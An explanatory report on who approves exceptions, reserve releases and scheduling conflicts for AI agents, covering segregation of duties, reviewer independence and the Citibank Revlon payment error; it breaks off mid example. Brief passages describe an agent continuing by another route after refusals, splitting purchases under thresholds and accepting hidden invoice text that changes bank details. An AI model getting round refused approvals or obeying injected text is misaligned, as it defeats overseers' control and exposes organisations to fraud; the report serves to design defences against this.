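# Human Reviewers for Automated Systems: Who Approves Exceptions, Reserve Use and Conflicts, and How Independent They Must Be

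## Exceptions, reserves and conflicts: what human reviewers are asked to decide

Organisations have long used automated systems for routine work such as paying invoices, ordering stock and drawing up timetables. More recently they have begun to give this work to AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out many steps without a person directing each one. They usually keep some decisions for people. An exception is a request to depart from a rule or limit that the system normally follows. A reserve is money or another resource that the organisation keeps out of the plan and releases only with separate approval. An operations conflict arises when two plans, instructions or claims on one resource cannot both be met.

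Keeping a person involved is commonly called "human in the loop". The term covers anyone who gives feedback, validates output or makes decisions while the system runs, so it specifies little about the person's role. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that rules on the subject rarely address whether overseers can realistically do what each decision requires. Reliability also depends heavily on who the overseer is and what they stand to gain or lose.

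### One agent, three requests

A hospital group might use an agent to buy supplies and schedule operating theatres. The agent works from a list of approved suppliers, an annual budget and a theatre timetable. In one week, it faces three situations that it is not allowed to settle alone.

The sterilising unit needs a £40,000 machine, and the only firm able to deliver in time is not on the approved list, so buying from it would be an exception. Great Western Hospitals, an English hospital trust, has rules for a similar case. Its *Standing Financial Instructions* (Bogle, Webb and Coles, 2026) normally requires procurement staff to obtain three quotations for a contract of that size. Skipping the competition requires a waiver from the chief finance officer or a site's finance director, and regular reports to the board's Audit Committee highlight every waiver above £10,000. If procurement staff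 have gone to the market and too few firms exist, they record the reasons and need no waiver. The reviewer therefore has to know the market, the purchasing rules and whether the firm is sound. The sterilising unit knows its machines best, but it wants this one by Friday and has little reason to look for another seller.

The trust's rules also guard against unnoticed exceptions. Staff must add up their spending with each supplier over a rolling twelve months, so five purchases of £5,000 count as £25,000. An agent that places many small orders could exceed a spending threshold without anyone intending to split a contract.

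On the scheduling side, a scanner breaks down and the agent requests £60,000 from the contingency fund to hire a mobile one. The supplier is on the list and the price is fair. The reviewer still has to judge whether this is the sort of event the fund exists for, and what else might need the money before the year ends. The radiology manager cannot know that. At Great Western, the chief finance officer, who sees the whole account, must authorise an order with no budget behind it. But that officer has a stake too, and may refuse too readily if superiors judge them on the year-end balance.

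Finally, orthopaedics and gynaecology both claim the same theatre on Thursday afternoon, and both claims are valid under the timetable. To settle this operations conflict, a reviewer needs to know the waiting lists, how urgent the cases are and which staff are available. According to *Operating theatre efficiency* (2024), the NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's guide for public hospitals in New South Wales, theatre time should follow demand for each service, to make waiting times more equal between patients. The agency's companion document, *Operating theatre governance models* (2024), gives the work to two committees. One, under the theatre nurse manager, meets at least monthly, fills short-term gaps in the timetable and passes on what it cannot resolve. The other sits at network or district level and controls the master timetable.

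A monthly committee cannot resolve scheduling conflicts that arise on the day of surgery. At the University of Toledo's hospital in Ohio, the surgical list closes at 2 p.m. the day before, and the *Surgical Services Policy* (2023) requires the anaesthetist in charge, working with the theatre supervisor, to approve later additions. Canberra Health Services generally takes emergency cases in order of clinical priority, and the emergency consultant anaesthetist takes over the theatre coordinator's duties out of hours.

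Giving the job to an anaesthetist makes sense because the surgeons have a large stake in the decision. *Operating Room Utilization Alone is Not an Accurate Metric* (2003), a study of how hospitals share out theatre time, notes that organisational conflict follows when a hospital cuts the allocation of a surgeon who uses little of it. At the University of Toledo, giving up a reserved session less than fourteen days ahead can lower a surgeon's usage figure, and a low enough figure for two consecutive months puts part of the allocation at risk. A surgeon who gives up a session now could therefore lose sessions later. For longer-term allocation, the university's *Block Scheduling* (2019) sets up a committee that includes three surgeons from different specialties and must develop a way of resolving disputes. These surgeons still have a stake in the decisions, but their interests compete.

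The hospital could not appoint one trusted person to make all of these decisions. The finance chief has no basis for ranking a hip replacement against a hysterectomy, and the anaesthetist in charge is unlikely to know when the trust may lawfully skip a tender.

The theatre dispute also shows why it matters to distinguish an operations conflict from a conflict of interest, which is a reviewer's personal or departmental stake in the decision. Two departments can need the same room at the same time even when everyone involved is disinterested, and a buyer who owns shares in a supplier has a conflict of interest even if no plans clash. The two kinds of conflict often occur together. If the head of orthopaedics decides who gets the theatre, he is settling an operations conflict while having a conflict of interest. Replacing him with a disinterested reviewer would remove the conflict of interest,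 but both departments would still need the theatre.

### Gates and separated duties

In each of these cases, the agent has to stop at an approval gate, a point at which an automated system must wait until a named reviewer says yes or no. A gate can go wrong in two ways before any reviewer looks at anything.

One risk is that the system never stops to refer a case to a reviewer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes as flawed the assumption that systems will hand unusual cases to people. A system may register high uncertainty and still carry on, particularly if its designers built in no explicit way to defer. It seems safer to trigger review based on facts that ordinary software can check, such as a supplier missing from the approved list, a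 payment coded to the contingency fund or a room with two bookings, than to rely on the agent to detect that a case is unusual.

The other is that the agent gets around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests from AI agents, one interviewee described refusing several requests, after which the agent continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit. If the finance director refuses the waiver and the agent then buys the same machine through a reseller on the approved list, the refusal has not stopped the purchase.

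The approval gate is based on an older rule, segregation of duties, which bars one person or system from both starting and approving the same action. The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual Volume 4* (2008) separates authorising, processing, recording and reviewing a transaction, and bars any individual from controlling all its key aspects. At Great Western, no one person may do all three of raising a request, receiving the goods and certifying the invoice, and the purchasing software blocks self-approval. An agent can unintentionally get around such a rule by raising an order through one employee's account and approving it through another's. The records will then show two names even though the agent took both steps.

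The "four eyes" rule goes further and requires a second person to check a decision that someone has made or is making. Great Western applies it to short-term borrowing, which two members of a panel must authorise, one of them the managing director or the chief finance officer. The EDPS describes two ways to do this. The reviewers can work in sequence, with one deciding and the other confirming or challenging the decision. They can also work in parallel, assessing the case at the same time without knowing each other's answers, so that neither influences the other.

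### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer at any of these gates needs independence, competence, authority to refuse, and time. Following Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS lists slightly different conditions: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. It treats time separately, as something the employer must provide.

Independence has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The first, organisational independence, means that the reviewer does not report to the people whose work is under review and is not paid or judged by them. This independence comes in degrees. Great Western's head of internal audit reports to the chief finance officer, whose department an auditor would want to examine, but may go directly to the chair or a non-executive director in exceptional circumstances. Reporting lines matter even when nobody gives an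 order. The EDPS cites experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending worked with AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness whether or not anyone had told them what those interests were.

Reviewers have error independence when their mistakes coincide with the maker's, or with each other's, no more often than chance predicts. An outside auditor who checks the agent's order against the same faulty price list is organisationally independent but will repeat the agent's mistake. Two colleagues who share a boss but consult separate sources may do much better. Parallel review helps because neither reviewer can rely on the other, but it does not protect against a misleading screen that both of them read. At Citibank in 2020, all three approvers held the same false belief.

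A reviewer's competence depends partly on training. The EDPS notes that some decisions, such as a credit score or a reading of a scan, may be impossible to challenge without expertise in the field. Competence also depends on what the reviewer can see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of AI agents working on users' files, describes a recurring problem in which a prompt shows a command but not its effects. A user who approves one short, routine-looking line then authorises whatever code is in the script it runs. The finance director would be in the same position if the hospital's prompt showed an order number and a price but did not mention the missing quotations.

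Reviewers can have formal authority that they are unable to use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories of support. According to the EDPS, advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides. Smaller obstacles have a similar effect. The University of Kent blog post *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* observes that a workflow already encourages approval if approving takes one click and rejecting takes several steps or a written justification.

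Review capacity is the number of cases that eligible reviewers can examine properly in a given period. An organisation can estimate it before delegating anything. When cases exceed that capacity, reviewers usually speed up, so no visible queue forms. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, many employees working under targets that rewarded volume passed notices without proper review.

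Automation bias and approval fatigue reduce whatever capacity reviewers have. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestion was wrong, regardless of experience. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which covers 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 repeat reviewers, reports rising approval and declining scrutiny. Rising approval alone might only mean that the code got better or that reviewers had learned what to trust, but practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*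 counts 80 reports, out of 290, in which the user's setup approved actions automatically. Some of these users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

### Before, during or afterwards

Reviewers' attention is limited, so an organisation has to choose when to use it. Only approval before an action can prevent a bad purchase, and *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US federal standard from GAO, Congress's audit office, therefore puts preventive controls first. But prior approval causes delay and takes a reviewer's time on every case. The Kent post warns that making staff approve hundreds of low-risk recommendations adds considerable work for very little protection.

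Monitoring during an action means a person watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. It suits the theatre list on the day of surgery, because Toledo aims to have its most urgent patients in theatre within thirty minutes, too soon for a committee to meet. But in 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working, which she called "an impossible task".

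In sampling afterwards, reviewers examine a selection of finished cases. This may be the only affordable way to check an agent's thousands of routine reorders. But the harm may already have happened, and reviewers may never find an error in a case outside the sample. The EDPS recommends raising the sampling rate where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

Organisations can combine these forms. Great Western's waivers need approval beforehand and go to the Audit Committee later. In an emergency, designated staff may place an order orally if an official order marked as a confirmation follows. The hospital group might reasonably require prior approval for using the unlisted supplier and the contingency fund, let the anaesthetist on duty decide about Thursday's theatre, and review a sample of the other cases. Whichever forms it chooses, the questions for each case are who had to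 approve it, whether they were independent, and whether they could do the work.

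## How spending approvals and reserve use are written into rules

Universities have had to spell out who may approve spending because thousands of their staff claim expenses and order goods, often with grants or donations that carry conditions. They wrote most of these rules for people filling in forms, but an approval gate for an AI agent needs the same parts and a few more.

### The parts of an approval rule

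The University of Colorado's *Guidance on Fiscal Roles and Approval Authority* says that when a member of staff claims money back, the departmental approver must have authority over that person and be in a position to deny the request. This rules out an assistant who would find it hard to refuse their boss's claim. The approver may still have an interest in the spending. For example, a head of department who approves a lecturer's conference trip may well have wanted the lecturer to go.

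Colorado also attaches fourteen certifications to the approver's signature, including that the expense is reasonable, fits the budget and complies with the relevant policies and laws. The approver also accepts personal accountability for the decision. An approver who cannot certify everything on the list must get the signature of someone who can. This seems a better test of competence than a job title because it is based on what the approver must be able to confirm.

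The approver must have authority over the requester, but an AI agent has no rank, so its request must include the name of the person it acts for. If the agent buys for a dean, the approver must be someone who can refuse a dean. Under an existing Colorado rule for a similar gap, a staff member who processes a transaction without keeping the written request counts as the requester.

Under the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How to review a policy exception request for an expense report*, every request goes to both a primary approver, the division's chief financial officer, and a backup, who is a delegate. Whoever acts first decides. The form lists the policies the claimant broke, the amount, the circumstances and the steps the claimant will take to avoid a repeat. Approving and rejecting take the same number of clicks, and neither requires a comment. This avoids favouring approval by making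 rejection harder, but it also means the record may contain no reason for the decision.

Having two approvers, either of whom can decide alone, keeps work moving when one is away, but it does not give each request two reviews. Suppose each approver would refuse 80% of the requests that ought to fail. If either may decide, the university stops 80% of them, because only one person's judgement counts. If both must agree and their mistakes are independent, both miss a bad request in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, so the university stops 96%. This improvement depends heavily on independence, which Citibank's three approvers lacked because they shared the same false belief.

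At Washington University in St. Louis, the department's approver has to notice an exception, note the reason on the transaction and forward it to the Senior Finance Approver. Exceptions for deans and other senior managers also go to an approver in the chief financial officer's (CFO's) office. Travel claims from these managers go automatically to the CFO, or to the controller if the CFO is away, and the general counsel approves the CFO's own travel. The automatic route looks safer because it depends on who is claiming, which software can check. Forwarding by hand fails if the departmental approver overlooks the exception or would rather not raise it.

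Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the University of California runs for the US Department of Energy, has the clearest limits on the approvers themselves. Its *Financial Approvals* (2023) sets a dollar limit for each approver and requires training before anyone receives signing authority. Nobody may give final approval to a transaction with an organisation in which they or an immediate relative have a significant financial interest. Each year the finance office asks managers to check whether their approvers still need signing authority and whether their limits are right.

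Taken together, these rules have seven parts.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event stops the work | University of Wisconsin–Madison: an expense that breaks policy |
| Threshold | The size at which more approval is necessary | Berkeley Lab: extra approvers for an invoice above $100,000 on an order above $1 million |
| Named role | Who decides | Washington University in St. Louis: the Senior Finance Approver |
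| Deputy | Who decides when that person is away | Washington University in St. Louis: the controller, for the CFO |
| Exclusions | Who may not decide | Berkeley Lab: anyone approving their own transaction, where it needs a further approval |
| Evidence | What the approver must see and keep | University of Colorado: written approval and supporting documents |
| Time limit | What happens if nobody answers | University of Colorado: small standing-order payments go out after 30 days |

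Time limits are easy to overlook. Wisconsin's instructions set no deadline, so a request can wait until someone acts. Colorado pays invoices of $5,000 or less on a standing purchase order after 30 days unless someone places a hold. Treating silence as approval may be tolerable where a person has already agreed to the standing order, but it would be a poor default for an agent's request to break a rule, because the busiest reviewers would approve the most requests by not responding.

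### Who may release a reserve

Deciding whether to use a reserve involves whose money it is, as well as whether a rule should give way. On its large construction projects, the US Department of Energy (DOE) keeps two reserves with different owners, which its Order 413.3B, first issued in 2010, calls management reserve and contingency. Management reserve is the part of the contract budget that the contractor holds back and controls. Contingency is project money that DOE keeps outside the contract and that federal staff control.

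In a simplified example, DOE expects a laboratory building to cost $130 million. The contract accounts for $100 million, of which the contractor has assigned $90 million to planned work and kept $10 million as management reserve. DOE holds another $25 million as contingency and expects to spend $5 million on its own costs.

The foundations then turn out to need $2 million more work than the contractor estimated. The work falls within the contract, so the contractor's project manager can move $2 million from management reserve into the foundations budget. This raises planned work to $92 million and lowers the reserve to $8 million, while the contract stays at $100 million and no payment is made yet. The contractor records the amount, the reason and the receiving account in a change log, and DOE can follow the remaining balance in the contractor's regular reports.

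Later, workers find contaminated soil that will cost $5 million to remove. This contract leaves that risk with the government. The contractor can propose a change but cannot draw on contingency. The federal project director, the DOE official responsible for the project, decides on the change if its cost is within the limits in the project's execution plan. A larger change goes to a more senior official or board. A contracting officer then modifies the contract. The contract rises to $105 million, contingency falls to $20 million and the project total stays at $130 million. If contingency ran out, the total would have to rise, and senior executives in the department would make that decision.

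In both cases, the reserve is held one level above the people whose work has cost more than planned. The contractor controls the reserve that the foundation team might need, and the government controls the one that the contractor might need. One reason is that releasing reserve can hide an overspend. If the team has spent $5 million against a $4 million budget, adding $1 million to the budget would make the two figures match, and the overspend would disappear from the report. Standard practice in earned value management, the method DOE uses to compare planned and actual cost, therefore forbids contractors from using management reserve to erase past overruns.

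The other reason is that a team leader, like the hospital's radiology manager, cannot know what else will need the money. Releasing it early leaves less for whoever asks last.

Under this arrangement, the contractor's project manager still has a stake in making the contractor look competent and may release management reserve too readily. But releasing reserve cannot enlarge the contract, and DOE can see the balance fall. The hospital's contingency fund could have a similar log, showing the balance before and after each release. The agent could prepare each entry but should not be able to change the balance until the chief finance officer approves.

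### Splitting a request

Any threshold that applies to single requests gives people a reason to split large requests into smaller ones. Under Colorado's rule on automatic payment, for example, four invoices of $4,900 on a standing order would be paid, for a total of $19,600, without anyone having to approve them first.

An agent might also try a smaller amount after the system blocks a larger one. A running total for each supplier, like the one at Great Western Hospitals, catches such splitting, intentional or not.

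If a rule totals spending only by supplier, an agent can stay under the approval limit by buying parts of one machine from several firms. The total should probably also cover requests with the same purpose or from the same department, and it should include every agent that can spend from the budget. A broader total catches more split purchases but also sends more legitimate ones to reviewers, so how broad it should be depends on how many cases they can handle.

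Reserves also need a running total, because releases that each seem sensible may together use up most of the fund. Ten releases of £9,000, for example, take £90,000 from a fund of £100,000. A rule can require a more senior approver once total releases pass, say, half the fund, whatever the size of the next request.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

In February 2026, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five American accounting and auditing associations, applied its widely used internal control framework to generative AI. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) advises organisations to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence. Human checking should be in proportion to the risk, which depends on how much damage an error could do, how fast it could spread and how hard it would be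 to notice.

Under COSO's guidance, checking an AI system's work can range from redoing it in full to sampling the unusual cases. In COSO's accounting example, an AI system matches entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves the posting after looking only at the AI's output. This approval adds authority to the decision but very little information. COSO calls this kind of approval reliance, and expects the organisation to keep a record of the prompt, configuration and model version, and to justify how it samples and resolves exceptions. COSO accepts a lighter record if the manager's staff redo the matching for all or some of the items.

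COSO allows some automated actions without human approval. In one of its examples, an agent that reconciles accounts posts a match by itself if its confidence is above a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a person to judge it. More than one party must approve a change to the threshold, and staff then sample the results to check whether accuracy has fallen.

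Strict control over threshold changes makes sense because setting a threshold amounts to approving in advance every case on the permitted side of it. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 matches a month, and lowering the required confidence from 95% to 90% takes 1,500 of them out of the review queue. Whoever lowered it has in effect approved 1,500 cases a month without seeing them. COSO lists "threshold creep" among the risks of automated processing, and a series of small reductions could remove as many cases from review as one large reduction.

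COSO's guidance on segregation of duties recommends that people who can configure an AI system should not approve or review its output. Otherwise an employee could loosen the agent's instructions and then approve the result. COSO extends the concern to agents that route work, since a routing rule can send a case to someone who should not review it. In its example, an internal audit system sent work to a junior employee because the data on staff expertise was wrong, and the organisation added a second check for high-risk papers. For an approval gate, it seems wise to go further and not let the agent choose the reviewer at all.

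COSO offers these controls as professional guidance with examples. It does not measure how many errors they catch, so an organisation that adopts them would still have to test its own reviewers.

### The FCA and agents that move money

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), set out its position on agentic AI on 24 November 2026. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or invest.

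A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplies the agent. The firm must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks follow and which controls can manage them in real time and under stress. When an instruction may have come from a customer's agent, the firm should work out whether it did, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. Albu writes that the FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on.

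None of these expectations sets an amount above which a person must approve a payment. Policy Authority's *AI Agent Governance*, a blog post from a seller of compliance software, recommends that firms set such thresholds and enforce them through the agent's access rights. This is the vendor's advice, but a firm probably could not demonstrate control over an agent's payments without some kind of limit. The post also cites the guidance's observation that agents without strict access controls have reached sensitive systems while pursuing legitimate aims.

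Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has also said that having people approve every action is unlikely to be realistic, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes her on the related difficulty of letting users securely authorise an agent to make many transactions. A customer who gives one broad consent, like the employee who sets COSO's threshold, agrees to payments that nobody has yet proposed.

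For now, few financial firms let agents go that far. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. Eighty percent had deployed agents, but only 22% used agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades or initiating payments. The regulators caution that the results may not hold for the whole sector.

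### Preparing and releasing the same payment

Under the ordinary rules on segregation of duties in accounting systems, it is fairly clear that one agent may not both prepare a payment and release it. The University of Missouri System, for example, separates authorisation, recording, verification, custody of assets and managerial review, and says that no individual should be able to initiate, approve and review the same action. COSO leaves the ordinary rules in force without restating them, and neither the confidence threshold nor the FCA's expectations settle the question.

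Having different people enter an invoice, check it against the order and send the money makes fraud harder, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. It also gives a second person the chance to notice an honest mistake. A single agent that does all three removes both safeguards. If a forged invoice contains hidden text that persuades the agent to accept new bank details, the agent will probably accept them again when it releases the payment, because it has no new information at that step.

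A second agent with different instructions might do better, but if it uses the same model and reads the same invoice, it may make the same mistake as the first. It may also approve requests too readily, as an AI manager did with concessions to customers in one of Anthropic's tests.

Companies have let software pay invoices automatically for decades. The software typically compares the invoice with an order that one person approved and a receipt that another person signed, and pays if all three agree. It is therefore carrying out a decision that people have made. An AI agent could do the same without breaking segregation of duties, provided that it cannot alter the order, the receipt or the supplier's bank details. If the agent also chooses the supplier or creates the order, it breaches segregation of duties, because no person has made the decision that the payment carries out.

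Berkeley Lab similarly separates the people who approve a request from those who can commit the laboratory's money. Only authorised procurement staff can commit it, once all the other approvals are in place. The lab also forbids approving expenses with another person's password. The equivalent for an agent is its own login that can create payments but not release them. Releasing a payment would require a person's credentials, which the agent cannot use.

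### Organisations with too few people

A charity with three employees cannot assign five duties to five different people. The University of Missouri System allows small departments to use "compensating controls", which are extra checks for when duties cannot be separated. These include audit trails that show who entered what, reconciliation of records between systems, exception reports that a supervisor signs, and more frequent reviews by managers.

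Missouri sets out four ways to assign authorisation, recording and verification to staff, with a manager reviewing in each. Three of them divide the work between two employees. The fourth gives all of it to one employee, which seems to conflict with Missouri's own minimum standard that nobody should perform more than two functions. Missouri also lets the scientist who leads a funded project authorise, verify and review its spending if other controls are adequate. Managerial review can hardly count as one of those controls, since the scientist is reviewing his or her own decisions.

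These controls mostly work after the money has gone. Missouri counts an error as found on time if someone finds it within two months of the end of the accounting month, so a wrong payment made on 1 January could be found at the end of March and still meet the deadline. By then, an agent that makes 20 payments each working day would have made more than 1,200. If the manager checks a random one in twenty payments, a single bad payment has a 5% chance of being in the sample. With ten bad payments, the chance of seeing at least one is about 40%, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

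The compensating controls may be enough for small payments that the organisation could recover or afford to lose. A hard spending limit makes that judgement easier. If software stops the agent at £2,000 a month and review may come three months late, about £6,000 is at risk. The controls are not enough for a large bank transfer or the release of a reserve, because the organisation may have no money left to protect by the time of the review.

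Automation can help a small organisation because an agent can do the recording, leaving people free to authorise and check. But it also adds the duty of configuring the agent. Suppose an office has two people, Anna, who configures the agent, and Ben, who approves its payments. If the agent prepares an expense claim for Ben, he cannot approve it because it is his own, and under COSO's rule Anna cannot either, because she configures the agent. The office needs a third person for these cases, such as a trustee, an outside accountant or a colleague from a partner organisation. Many banks will also require a second authorised person to approve a transfer before they release it, so the check happens before the payment instead of after.

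### A model approval table

The table below applies the seven parts to the hospital group's agent. The amounts and deadlines are illustrative, and a real organisation would set them based on its own losses and staffing. Any change to the table should need approval from more than one senior person, none of whom configures the agent.

The rules for what happens when nobody responds have to differ by type of decision. If nobody answers a request for an exception or for use of a reserve, the agent can wait, and the usual result is a delay. If nobody settles a conflict between two operations that need the same operating theatre, one of them will be late or cancelled anyway, so the rule has to pass the decision to a deputy quickly.

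| Part | Exceptions | Reserve use | Operations conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The supplier is not on the approved list, or quotations are missing | An order or payment draws on the contingency fund | Two bookings claim the same theatre or staff |
| Threshold | One approver up to £25,000 per supplier over twelve months, two above that | One approver up to £50,000, two above that or once releases pass half the fund | One approver for a clash within the week; a committee for the master timetable |
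| Named role | Site finance director | Chief finance officer | Anaesthetist in charge |
| Deputy | Finance director of another site | Deputy chief finance officer | Emergency consultant anaesthetist |
| Second approver, where needed | Chief finance officer | Managing director | Not applicable |
| Exclusions | The requester, anyone with an interest in the supplier, and whoever configures the agent | The manager whose budget would overspend, and whoever configures the agent | Surgeons from either specialty, and whoever configures the agent |
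| Evidence | Quotations sought, reason for the exception, total spending with the supplier | Cause of the need, fund balance before and after, other likely claims | Clinical urgency, waiting times, available staff |
| Time limit | Two working days, then the deputy; no purchase without an answer | Two working days, then the deputy; no release without an answer | Two hours, or 15 minutes on the day of surgery, then the deputy by telephone |

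## Citibank's 2020 Revlon payment: three approvers with the same mistaken belief

On 11 August 2020, Citibank mistakenly sent about $894 million of its own money to a group of lenders. Approval rules often require an additional approver for risky payments, but Citibank already required three people to approve a loan payment, and all three believed the money would stay inside the bank.

### How the payment went out

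The lenders loaned the cosmetics company Revlon $1.8 billion in 2016. Citibank acted as their agent, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the error in detail in its opinion on who could keep the money, *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022).

Five of the lenders were swapping their shares of the loan for shares of a newer one, and Revlon owed them interest up to the day of the swap. To simplify administration, Revlon decided to pay interest to every lender, about $7.8 million in total. Nobody meant to repay the principal, which was not due for another three years.

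The easiest way to enter the transaction in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, and perhaps the only way, was to record it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. That produced the right interest payments, but also a payment of $894 million in principal. Because most of its payments went to outside parties, Flexcube sent every payment out by wire unless someone overrode the default. Staff therefore had to divert the principal to a "wash account", which would keep the money inside the bank.

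Under the bank's manual, staff had to override the default by setting three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, to the number of the wash account. The employee who entered the payment set only PRINCIPAL. He, the colleague who checked his work and the manager who gave final approval all believed that this one field was enough. The mistake is understandable, since the name PRINCIPAL suggests that the field controls where the principal goes.

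Under Citibank's "six-eye" approval procedure, a maker enters a payment, a checker verifies it, and an approver reviews the work of both. For the Revlon payment, the maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a contractor based in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. At 5:45 p.m. the maker emailed the checker that the principal was going to the wash account and the interest to the lenders. The checker reviewed the entry, agreed, and passed it to the approver, who replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

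When the checker tried to release the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and a prompt to continue. The warning did not show the amount or whether the money was interest, principal or both. The checker wanted the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "YES". He would presumably have seen the same warning if all three fields had been set correctly. If so, he could not have used it to tell a correct payment from a mistaken one.

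Just before seven, the maker sent the checker screenshots that listed both $7.8 million and $894 million under "Amount Paid". The maker noticed nothing wrong, because he thought the $894 million was the transfer to the wash account.

The checker had passed the payment in the evening. He found the error the next morning, when his routine comparison of the previous day's debits and credits showed a very large gap. He caught it this time because he was looking at where the money had gone instead of how his team had filled in the form. The mistaken belief still persisted for a while. The approver warned his team that Flexcube "is not working properly", and the staff took several hours to learn that they had left two fields unset.

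### Getting the money back

Citibank began asking for the principal back that afternoon. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned some $385 million. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. Revlon was in such poor shape that its debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so they had a strong reason to keep a full repayment.

Citibank sued, and in 2021 a federal judge ruled for the ten managers. He relied on a New York rule that sometimes lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment that settles a real debt, if the creditor did not induce the mistake and had no notice of it. In September 2022 the Second Circuit vacated that judgment and sent the case back. It held that the managers had notice of the mistake, and that the rule did not protect lenders whose loan was not yet due. None of the ten had called Citibank or Revlon to ask about the payment.

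Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes that needed automating, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. Automation could remove the typing, but if the person specifying the automated process believed that one field was enough, that mistake could affect every later payment.

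### What error independence means

The payment formally satisfied segregation of duties. Different people entered, checked and approved it, and the final approver worked for a different company from the other two. Nothing in the court's account suggests that any of them stood to gain from a wrong decision. But they lacked error independence, because all three held the same mistaken belief.

When two reviewers' errors are independent, the share of bad cases that both miss is the product of their miss rates, as in the earlier example of two approvers who must both agree.

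Miss rates vary from case to case, however. Let m₁ be the chance that the first reviewer misses a particular bad case, and m₂ the chance that the second does. If the two judge each case separately, the chance that both miss it is m₁ × m₂. Averaging over all the bad cases, which the letter E stands for, gives

P(both miss) = E[m₁m₂] = E[m₁]E[m₂] + Cov(m₁, m₂)

The first term on the right is the value we would expect if the reviewers' errors were independent. The second, the covariance, is positive when the cases that are hard for one reviewer also tend to be hard for the other, even if the two never speak.

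This reasoning comes from software engineering. Engineers hoped to make critical systems reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the outputs, assuming that the versions would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that writing programs separately does not guarantee that they fail independently. In their model all the versions come from one population of programmers, so m₁ and m₂ are the same and the covariance becomes the variance of difficulty across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for any real task.

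Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* found that separately written programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification, for deciding whether radar reflections came from a threatening object. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Across a million tests, every program was right more than 99% of the time and six never failed, yet on some tests eight of the 27 failed together. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts were hardest. Reviewing a payment is a different task from writing a program, so the rates do not carry over, but there is no obvious reason why reviewers would be less likely to find the same things hard.

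Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the formula to AI models that write software and models that check it. He argues that a maker and a checker built from the same model or similar training data are likely to share blind spots even when they belong to different companies, so an organisation should measure their independence instead of inferring it from an organisation chart. He defines a coincident-failure ratio to measure it. The numerator is the share of the maker's output that is flawed and gets past the checker. The denominator is the maker's flaw rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate on flaws from other sources. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the checker misses a larger share of this maker's flaws than of flaws from other sources.

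Adapted to two reviewers of the same cases, the ratio becomes

ratio = P(both miss) ÷ [P(first misses) × P(second misses)]

It is also the second reviewer's miss rate on the bad cases the first missed, divided by the second's miss rate on all bad cases. This reading is probably more useful, because an organisation pays for a second reviewer to catch what the first missed.

### A worked example

Suppose a fifth of the errors in a payments office come from mistaken beliefs that everyone there shares, like the one about the PRINCIPAL field. The office's two reviewers always miss these errors, and each independently misses 10% of the rest.

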